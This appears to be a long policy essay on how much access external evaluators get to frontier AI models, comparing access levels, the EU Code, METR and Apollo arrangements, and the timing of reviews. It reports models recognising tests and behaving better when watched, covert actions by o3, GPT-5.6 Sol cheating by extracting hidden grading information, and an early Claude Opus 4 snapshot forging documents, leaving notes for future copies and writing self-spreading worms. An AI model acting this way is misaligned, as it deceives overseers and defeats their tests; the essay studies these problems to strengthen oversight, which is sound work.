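People who want more access often reply that other industries share valuable secrets with outsiders. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and all the data they need for the audit. They add that outside assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that precautions already common in other industries can probably address most of the risk.

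The comparison works well for test results, logs and internal documents, which resemble what auditors already read. It works less well for weights, because they are the core of the product and anyone with enough computing power can run them. By contrast, a social network's source code is of limited use without its users, and a thief who copies a bank's accounts doesn't get its money. A developer could sue an evaluator who leaked the weights, but a court couldn't recover them from a foreign intelligence service.

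But evaluators don't usually need their own copy of the model. The developer can keep the weights on its servers and let evaluators run tests through a controlled connection or at its offices. This makes the comparison with auditors much closer, though Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed access to a model's internals could still help someone reconstruct parts of it. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing but think legal and political obstacles make it hard to arrange across borders. For remote testing, they favour secure hardware that hides data even from the people operating the computer. In 2025 they said it was unknown whether such hardware could handle models with billions of parameters.

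Auditing is therefore a good precedent for letting evaluators work with a model's weights while the developer keeps control of them, but a poor precedent for sending evaluators a copy.

### Leaks on record

A leak traced to an evaluator would greatly strengthen the case for limited access, but there appears to be no public example of a safety evaluator leaking a frontier model's weights or a developer's training secrets. The closest example involving weights is Meta's LLaMA model. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and that the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta had put few restrictions on what it handed over, so the leak is strong evidence against giving out copies but weak evidence about the risks of supervised access.

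The closest case involving an evaluator came in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used that person's credentials and details from a data breach at another company to find the model, and got in on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. It isn't clear whether the contractor tested models for safety or did more routine work.

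The group reportedly used the model without obtaining its weights or design. They only needed to send it queries, so a rule limiting evaluators to queries wouldn't have stopped them, though tighter control of logins might have.

The absence of worse cases is only mildly reassuring. Companies have little reason to publicise leaks, and Hurel and colleagues note that no comprehensive system exists for reporting them. Evaluators have also rarely had deep access, so they have had few chances to leak anything very valuable.

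Testing directly whether limited access is enough would be more useful than another leak. Researchers could give some teams the public version of a model and others much deeper access, then compare their conclusions. If the teams with less access kept reaching the same conclusions, developers would have a strong case for not offering more. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't cite any comparison of this kind.

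## The case for inside access

Nobody seems to have run that comparison on a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried full access to a closed model's internals, although researchers had used such access on openly released models to find harmful behaviour and hidden weaknesses. So people who want deeper access argue mainly from questions that evaluators can't answer from a model's outputs, and from a few experiments in which looking inside a model changed the result.

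*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting auditors inspect a model's internals, its training and the company's governance records, see how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff. The paper argues that published reports rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company played down a bad result. Publishing more wouldn't fix this, because some of the details should stay secret and most readers couldn't interpret them. The paper also warns against judging a company by testing only one part of it. A model might pass every test while the company keeps the weights on a poorly protected server, or lets its own staff use a stronger model that outsiders don't know about.

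Five of the 48 authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which would get more access if companies took this advice. Developers have an interest in the opposite conclusion, so it is better to look at what an evaluator would learn from each kind of access.

### What each kind of access adds

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 hard hacking tasks and it fails 40 of them. The model may be unable to do them, but it may also have refused without making that clear or done badly on purpose (known as sandbagging), or the test may be broken because a server it relies on is down. All of these can produce the same wrong answers.

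Reading the chain of thought is the easiest way to start working out why a model failed a task. If the model writes that the server isn't responding, the evaluator can fix the server and try again. If it writes that it shouldn't help with an attack, the evaluator has learned about its refusals but very little about its skill. Evaluators ask for the raw chain because developers often show customers only a summary. But even the raw chain may not include everything that affects the model's answer.

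Evaluators can go further by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a bit more on examples of their own. They might use a few hundred examples in which it cooperates fully on much easier hacking tasks. If the model then solves 35 of the 50 hard tasks instead of 10, it almost certainly had the ability all along, since a few hundred easy examples wouldn't teach it that much. Charnock and colleagues think this gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do. It also mimics what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning. But if the examples contain solutions to the hard tasks, the score will rise whether or not the model was holding back.

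Output probabilities mostly save time. Imagine that a model, asked whether to switch off a monitor, answers "yes" once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a single "yes". One who can read the probabilities needs a single attempt, because the model has given "yes" a probability of 0.001. For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies together the probability of each token, given the tokens before it:

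P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

So an answer of four tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.036.

Reading a model's answer probabilities also makes test scores less noisy. If a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points from chance alone, and reading the probabilities removes that error. This works worst on the models that evaluators worry about most. When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of its answer depends on the reasoning, and there are too many possible chains of reasoning to add up. A dangerous answer can also be worded in too many ways to add up the probability of each.

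Activations are the numbers that a model calculates internally between reading a prompt and producing the next token. Researchers can search them for signs of a concept, such as "this is a test". One common method is to write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they look like a test, record the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other:

d = average activation on test-like prompts − average activation on realistic prompts

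For a new prompt with activation h, the researchers calculate h · d by multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. A high score suggests that the model is treating the prompt as a test. Researchers call this detector a probe. They can also steer the model by subtracting a multiple of d from h while it is running, then see whether it behaves differently. This is a useful check because the probe might only detect the stilted wording that tests tend to have. In the hacking example, an evaluator could steer the model away from treating the tasks as a test and see whether it solved more of them.

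Documents can answer some questions that testing can't. Training records might show that the model had already seen the solutions to the ten tasks it passed. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, might forbid hacking. Internal test records might show that the developer's own staff got the model through 30 of the 50 tasks with better tools. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, an evaluator can't find out by querying the model whether the company's monitors cover every place where the company uses it.

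Evaluators can use interviews to learn things nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a test. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR used interviews with key employees, written answers to its questions and internal documents, including the Anthropic stress-testing team's draft review of the same report. But people misremember things, and few employees like criticising their employer to an outsider, so an evaluator should check what they say against the records.

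One kind of access doesn't make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who had all the training data would still find it very hard to detect a hidden trigger just by querying the model.

### Models that recognise a test

The argument for white-box access with the most experimental support concerns evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that models can often tell when someone is testing them, behave better when they suspect it, and don't always write their suspicions down. If so, an evaluator who sees only answers and chains of thought could be badly misled.

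Models very likely notice tests. System cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all record the models speculating about whether they were being tested.

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether such thoughts affect behaviour, using OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. They measured covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. When they removed remarks about testing from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The two starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers began with different sets of reasoning.

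Editing a model's reasoning lets evaluators compare its behaviour on the same task with and without the thought that it is in a test, a comparison that tests of AI models usually lack. In the removal experiment, an evaluator who saw only the unedited version would have reported little more than half the rate that appeared without those thoughts. Edited reasoning is slightly unnatural, which might itself disturb the model's behaviour, but this probably doesn't explain the result because the two edits pushed the rate in opposite directions.

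Still, o3 acted covertly 18.6 percent of the time even with the extra remarks about testing, so ordinary tests would have revealed the problem. A model that misbehaved rarely, and only when it saw no sign of a test, would be much harder to catch. Anthropic has tried a more direct approach on newer models. When it steered Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview away from recognising tests, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

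Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in the chain of thought. In Mythos Preview, it used probes and a tool that puts activations into words, and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness that the model mentioned. Later it used Natural Language Autoencoders, in which one model describes activations in words and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16 percent of the time, although the model under study had never explicitly mentioned it.

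I think these numbers are less solid than the o3 results, because there is no independent record of what a model noticed, so the tools can't be checked against one. Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. The measured rates don't support an assumption that strong, but it is a sensible working rule for the worst risks, because an evaluator without access to activations can't tell which clean results to distrust.

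Apollo Research therefore asks for access to raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, the relevant tools, and models with reduced safeguards. If a developer can steer its model away from recognising tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

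Parity is probably the most practical of these proposals. It doesn't require anyone to agree on how much access is enough, and the developer has already built the tools. But a developer that barely looks inside its own models would have to give outsiders very little access.

### Two scales for access and assurance

"Deep access" can mean many things, so Charnock and colleagues divide it into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

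| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | When it might be enough | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query it, including checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read the raw chain of thought; switch filters on and off | Minor updates, or new models that pose little risk | Basic assurance, with obvious weaknesses found |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune it on any data; see output probabilities and filter responses; control how it picks tokens | Models with significant jumps in ability | More reliable estimates of ability, and a more targeted search for weaknesses |
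| AL3, white-box | See and change its activations; fine-tune it towards any objective; inspect the filters directly | Very large jumps in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluator's results | The most accurate view of the model's limits, and a check on the developer's own reported results |

AL2 also includes more information about how the developer runs its tests and sets up the model for use. AL3 adds more detail on training data and safeguards, full reports of internal tests, and more time. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without much risk to security. Even AL1 provides more access than the term "black-box" suggests, because it includes a helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought, which the public product does not.

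Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor would make fewer assumptions still. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

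They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

An evaluator could rank high on the first scale and low on the second. With AL3 access to one model, they might understand it extremely well but still have to take the company's word that customers will get the same model. They also couldn't tell whether the company was using a more dangerous model internally. Data monitoring committees wouldn't reach the top of the second scale either. They see all the results for each arm of the trial, but other people collected and checked the data, and a committee would struggle to detect a careful fraud.

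### What the EU Code means by "appropriate"

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code allows three standards for what is appropriate:

- best practice, meaning the methods that developers generally accept as the best for assessing and reducing serious risks;
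- the state of the art, meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice;
- more innovative methods, which go beyond the state of the art.

Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and treat AL1 as the minimum. Meeting one of the lower standards doesn't guarantee that a developer complies.

Their reading of the Code involves some guesswork. For example, the Code requires signatories to give outsiders the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that outsiders should get the same before release, because the costs and security risks are similar. The inference is reasonable, but a company's lawyers could easily disagree, and Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation.

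Charnock and colleagues class access to activations for outside evaluators as "more innovative" because no developer had offered it. Apollo Research points out that the Code's description of adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes, where appropriate, activations, gradients (which show how changing each internal number would change the output) and the raw scores behind the output probabilities. Apollo wants EU guidelines to clarify what counts as state-of-the-art access, and thinks it should include activations for loss-of-control risks.

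The dispute is about whether "state of the art" means the best that companies currently offer or the best that anyone knows how to do. Under the first reading, companies could keep the standard low by not offering more. The Code's reference to the forefront of research fits Apollo's view better.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see those models' raw chain of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

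Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic's stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They have roughly the same access to the company's systems as its in-house risk assessors. Presumably METR can't open anything that is closed to those assessors.

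METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it has no veto over them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories defined in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. Anthropic cites details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information that it can't share publicly.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a commitment from Amodei under which embedded evaluators do more than test models. They also verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but METR doesn't have the state power that backs those examiners.

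AI evaluators often don't know which records matter until they find them. Someone with an employee's access might come across a worrying discussion among engineers that no document request would have covered. Data monitoring committees can oversee a clinical trial without this kind of access because the trial's protocol defines most of the important outcomes in advance, so a statistician can put nearly everything the committee needs into one report.

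OpenAI's approach is closer to a list of document requests. In November 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements in detail. Each evaluator gets the access OpenAI thinks its assessment needs, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

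Apollo Research's part of the OpenAI work shows why it wants to be inside. It is sending six people for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developer's intentions:

| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| Training gave models no incentive for subversion | Training data, and records of what the training rewarded |
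| Strong tests don't bring out subversion | Access to the models |
| Models haven't attempted it during internal use | Logs and incident records |
| The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable | The monitoring system, and tests of whether the chain of thought can be trusted |

The right-hand column is inferred from the claims, but it would be hard to argue that queries alone could settle any claim but the second. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside models), will analyse model internals. In January, Charnock and colleagues could find no example of this kind of outside work on a closed model. But the main readers of Goodfire's analysis will be OpenAI's own researchers, so it may do more to improve the models than to inform an independent verdict.

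### When access doesn't rescue the test

An evaluator can have excellent access and still run a bad test. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, argued in October 2026 that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She also pointed to the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. A weaker model with a better harness might outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator with a poor harness could underestimate a model even with full access to its internals. Gyges adds that METR doesn't have enough staff to be a serious check on Anthropic.

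METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the problem. METR had access to the "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. Few outside evaluators had more access at the time, but all of this access to the model was AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It does this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly of this form:

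chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. But according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were 16 hours or longer, so METR had very little data in the range it needed to estimate h.

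METR also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
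|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

White-box access wouldn't have given METR more long tasks. It might have helped with the cheating, since evaluators could try to fine-tune the model to stop and then retest it. But someone would still have to decide how to score a model that cheats on a task it might have been able to solve honestly.

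METR nevertheless used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, and that its abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of other leading models. Something similar happened earlier that month with Claude Mythos 5, when METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results fitted the existing trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that reading.

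The two evaluations are therefore evidence for sharing company records, but poor evidence for giving evaluators more access to the model. METR also relied partly on the developers' own information in these evaluations, which is a drawback for an outside check. More records don't always produce a clear answer either. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations.

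Evaluators may need company records even to interpret a chain of thought. If a developer trains against the chain of thought, penalising a model for the bad intentions it writes down, the model might learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning therefore has to know how the developer trained the model, which the reasoning won't show. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids such training.

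## Which versions of a model evaluators need, and when

Developers usually keep training a model while outsiders test it. An evaluator might spend the first week of September testing one version, and at the end of the month customers might get another that has more training, a web browser and a different filter. Both versions have the same name, but the evaluator's verdict strictly applies only to the first.

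### Five versions of a model

A developer could give evaluators a checkpoint from partway through training, a helpful-only model, or a release candidate, which is the version it intends to ship unless somebody finds a problem. Evaluators could also test the deployed system, which includes the weights and the tools, instructions and safeguards that customers get. Some models never leave the company, perhaps because they cost too much to run or are too dangerous to sell.

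| Version | What a verdict on it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoint | What training had produced by that date | What later training added or removed |
| Helpful-only model | Roughly what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals | How often the public product would refuse |
| Release candidate | How the weights that are about to ship behave | The effect of last-minute changes and of tools added later |
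| Deployed system | What customers can get out of it now | What the weights could do without the safeguards, and what the next update will change |
| Internal model, never released | What the developer's own staff and AI agents are working with | The risk from the public product, which may be weaker but reaches far more people |

Dangerous abilities usually carry over from one version of a model to the next. If a March checkpoint can break into a company's network, the April version very probably can too, because developers train models to become more skilled and refusal training tends to hide abilities rather than erase them. But if the March checkpoint fails, the April version might still succeed, so a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability may not apply to the next version.

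Behaviour is harder to predict, since a round of training can add or remove a habit of deceiving people. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* mentions that evaluation awareness emerged late in training, so an evaluator with only an earlier checkpoint would have missed it.

New tools or changes to safeguards can make a safety verdict out of date even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, software that other people wrote for running the model substantially improved its coding.

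Developers also update models that are already on sale. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that the scores it gives for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. A verdict on "GPT-5.6" is therefore incomplete without a date, a list of tools and safeguards, and some way to identify the weights. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file, would work because it changes if anyone alters the file. Someone would still have to check that customers are using the model with that hash.

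### Early snapshots of o1 and Claude Opus 4

In late 2024, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 rather than the version OpenAI released. This was easy to miss, and at least one commentator assumed METR had tested the finished model.

The American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, also tested an early version. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that this version lacked some of the planned safeguards and made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its output. Their staff adjusted the prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and ran the tests again. The model then solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models.

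The institutes warned that a version with better tool use might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions. Their result is useful as a rough minimum for what the finished o1 can do, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the remaining 55 percent of the challenges.

In 2025, an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 seems to have behaved much worse than the finished model. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test the snapshot for sabotage and deception, and Apollo found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it advised against deploying it, even inside the company.

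Anthropic attributed most of this to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several changes to the training to fix the problem. In Anthropic's own tests, including one with an app that sold sham medical products, early snapshots went along with the deception almost every time, while the finished model went along with it much less often.

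But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It relied on similar scenarios from its own automated audit, and believed the model now behaved roughly like others on the market.

A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again for the final version, but considered companies that don't admit such risks at all far worse. Both points seem fair. Apollo already had the tests, so running them again would probably have taken little work, and it would have shown whether the fix worked on the tests that had produced the warning. Apollo's verdict covered only an unreleased version, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's assurance about the released one.

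### What evaluators can do in a week

The British institute received a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the release, and Apollo also tested a snapshot. Anthropic calls these "late pre-deployment snapshots", but the evaluators, in their summaries in the same document, call theirs "an early snapshot", so it is hard to tell how close the snapshots were to the finished model. Anthropic found no significant differences between the snapshots and the final version in anything it or the evaluators had studied, but it gives no figures for this comparison.

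The institute found that the snapshot remarked on being in a test 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo found no strategic deception on tasks where other models deceived up to 12 percent of the time, but Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Both groups noticed test recognition, the most important problem, within days but didn't have time to work out how much it mattered.

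A later project by the institute gives some idea of what evaluators could do with more time. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research. They wanted their tests to look like real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they inspected the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers and rebuilt its tools. They also collected records of their colleagues' use of Claude Code, then showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which came from a test.

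On ordinary coding tasks, the best model picked correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models could still recognise many of the sabotage tests. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they might have missed a model that attempts sabotage only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

Nobody needed a verdict on the earlier checkpoint of the Opus 4.5 snapshot, but its responses helped the team choose research topics likely to provoke unusual behaviour, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. Evaluators who first get access to a model a week before release have to do both this exploration and the actual testing in the same few days.

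Charnock and colleagues say that with one to three weeks, evaluators can mostly use ready-made tests and find obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix tests that break and repeat those with unclear results. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test period, for example if seeing output probabilities means evaluators need fewer runs. But a lot of extra documentation helps little if evaluators don't have time to read it.

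Evaluators who start earlier have more time to test, but the model may change before release. The British institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that is similar enough to the final one, but it said that how to define "similar" is an open scientific question.

A sensible compromise would be for evaluators to spend four weeks testing the proxy, then two or three days repeating the most informative tests on the release candidate. If Anthropic had arranged this for Opus 4, Apollo could have judged both versions without delaying the release much.

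### METR's one-month window

METR has also tried reviewing companies at set times, regardless of what they are releasing. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) announced a plan to regularly assess whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. The first assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

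Any company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, until the company approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started the process and dropped out. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decision to allow this.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Its evidence included six benchmarks, incidents that companies had reported privately, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

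METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this kind of periodic review much more promising for misalignment risks than reviewing a single model at its public release. METR thinks the breadth of access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

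### Releases or the calendar

Most evaluators now test models just before release, and there are good reasons to do so. A release might increase the number of people who can misuse a model from a few thousand employees to hundreds of millions of customers. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back. Just before release, the evaluator also has one version to test and one decision to inform.

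Calendar reviews, however, can arrive late. The Frontier Risk Report came out on 19 May 2026, about nine weeks after its window closed. On 8 May, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). The review found that the report didn't adequately support its claim that automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very low catastrophic risk. Twenty days later, Anthropic published the system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report came after a similar lag, on 20 October and 5 November.

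A developer can also plan around a fixed calendar. If a review window closes on 16 March, the developer could wait until the 17th to start using a stronger model. Even without such planning, if there are two reviews a year, a model that appears at a random time will wait about three months on average for the next one.

The case for testing on a schedule is that much of the danger comes before release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR accepts that pre-release testing can prevent many harms. But it argues that before a powerful model is released, the company's own staff could misuse it, the model could act against the company, or thieves could steal its weights. METR therefore wants tests earlier in development, and forecasts of a model's abilities before training starts.

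*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard about it. Anthropic also let staff use several early snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 during the later stages of training. An evaluator who first gets access a week before release is too late to prevent harm from the earlier internal use.

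A review at release may also cover the wrong model. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the abilities of its most capable model. Evaluators who tested only new releases would have examined Opus 4.8 instead of that model, which could presumably do more harm.

Reviews that delay releases may make things worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that if a company holds back a model but keeps developing and using stronger ones internally, the gap between what insiders and the public have will grow. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows its development and internal use. This is a good argument against relying on release reviews alone, but a less convincing one against testing before release, because a few days' delay would add little to a gap that may already be several months.

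A review at release seems right for misuse by the public. The case for regular reviews is stronger when the risk is theft of the model or AI agents working against their own developer, because those risks depend on the most capable model the company has, whether or not the company releases it.

### How trials time their looks

Clinical trials often schedule interim analyses by how much data has come in. The committee in the antibiotics trial, for example, meets once a set number of patients have finished, however long that takes. This avoids meetings with nothing new to review.

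An AI company could similarly call in evaluators after a significant change, such as a large increase in the computing power used to train a model or a decision to let agents work without supervision. One informal proposal is that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. A rule like this would make it harder to avoid a review by choosing a convenient date, though the company would still have to report the change honestly.

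Each interim review of a trial also needs recent data. The statistician picks a cut-off date, and the committee's report covers the results up to then. If the committee meets on 1 June with data up to 1 March, it won't know about any deaths after that date. Because the drug hasn't changed, the committee can still combine the older results with the new ones at its next meeting.

AI evaluators can't safely combine test results from different versions of a model. If they run 5,000 tests on a March version and 5,000 on a June version, they have only 5,000 tests of the June version, because training after March may have introduced a fault. A three-month delay is therefore more serious for an AI evaluator than for a trial committee.

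### Passing on the fifth attempt

Testing many versions and reporting only the best result is especially misleading when a test often misses faults. In an invented example, a test catches a certain fault 80 percent of the time. A developer submits five versions that all have the fault, and the test results are independent. The chance that at least one version passes is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

So the developer has a 67 percent chance of being able to show a pass, even though it hasn't fixed anything.

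Suppose a model without the fault always passes the test, and an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that all five versions have the fault or that none do. The table shows how likely the fault is, given what the evaluator learns.

| What the evaluator knows | Chance that the fault is there |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The developer tested one version, and it passed | 17% |
| The developer tested five versions, and at least one passed | 40% |
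| One version passed and the other four failed | 100% |

The passing result is the same in the last three rows, and only the rest of the record is different.

A developer that sees a failure will usually try to fix it, so a pass on the fifth attempt might be genuine. Evaluators therefore also need to know what changed between the fourth version and the fifth. They have some reason to believe the result if the developer found and fixed a serious mistake in the training data, but if the developer only made the model faster, the pass was probably luck. The worst case is that the developer trained the fifth version on the test's own scenarios, because the model may then have learned to pass the test while keeping the fault.

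Evaluators can repeat the test on the version that passed. A faulty version would pass three independent runs only 0.8 percent of the time. But repeating the test helps only when the test misses the fault by chance. If the fault appears only in long conversations and the test uses short ones, the faulty version will pass every time.

A useful record lists the versions tested, the dates, the full results, the changes between versions, and any use of the test material in training. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep stable access to models after newer ones replace them. Evaluators could then repeat old tests, and companies would find it harder to publish only their best runs.

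### Measuring how much models change

Developers could find out with fairly little effort how far a verdict on one version applies to the next. They could run the same tests on checkpoints from six, four and two weeks before a release, then on the release candidate and the deployed system, and publish all the results.

The evidence so far is limited and mixed. Besides Anthropic's statement about Sonnet 4.5, there is a small, accidental comparison by Souly and colleagues, who had to use the released Opus 4.5 for one measurement because the snapshot wasn't available. The two versions gave very similar results on other measures of how well the models could recognise a test when asked. But Opus 4 changed a great deal between the early snapshot Apollo tested and the release.

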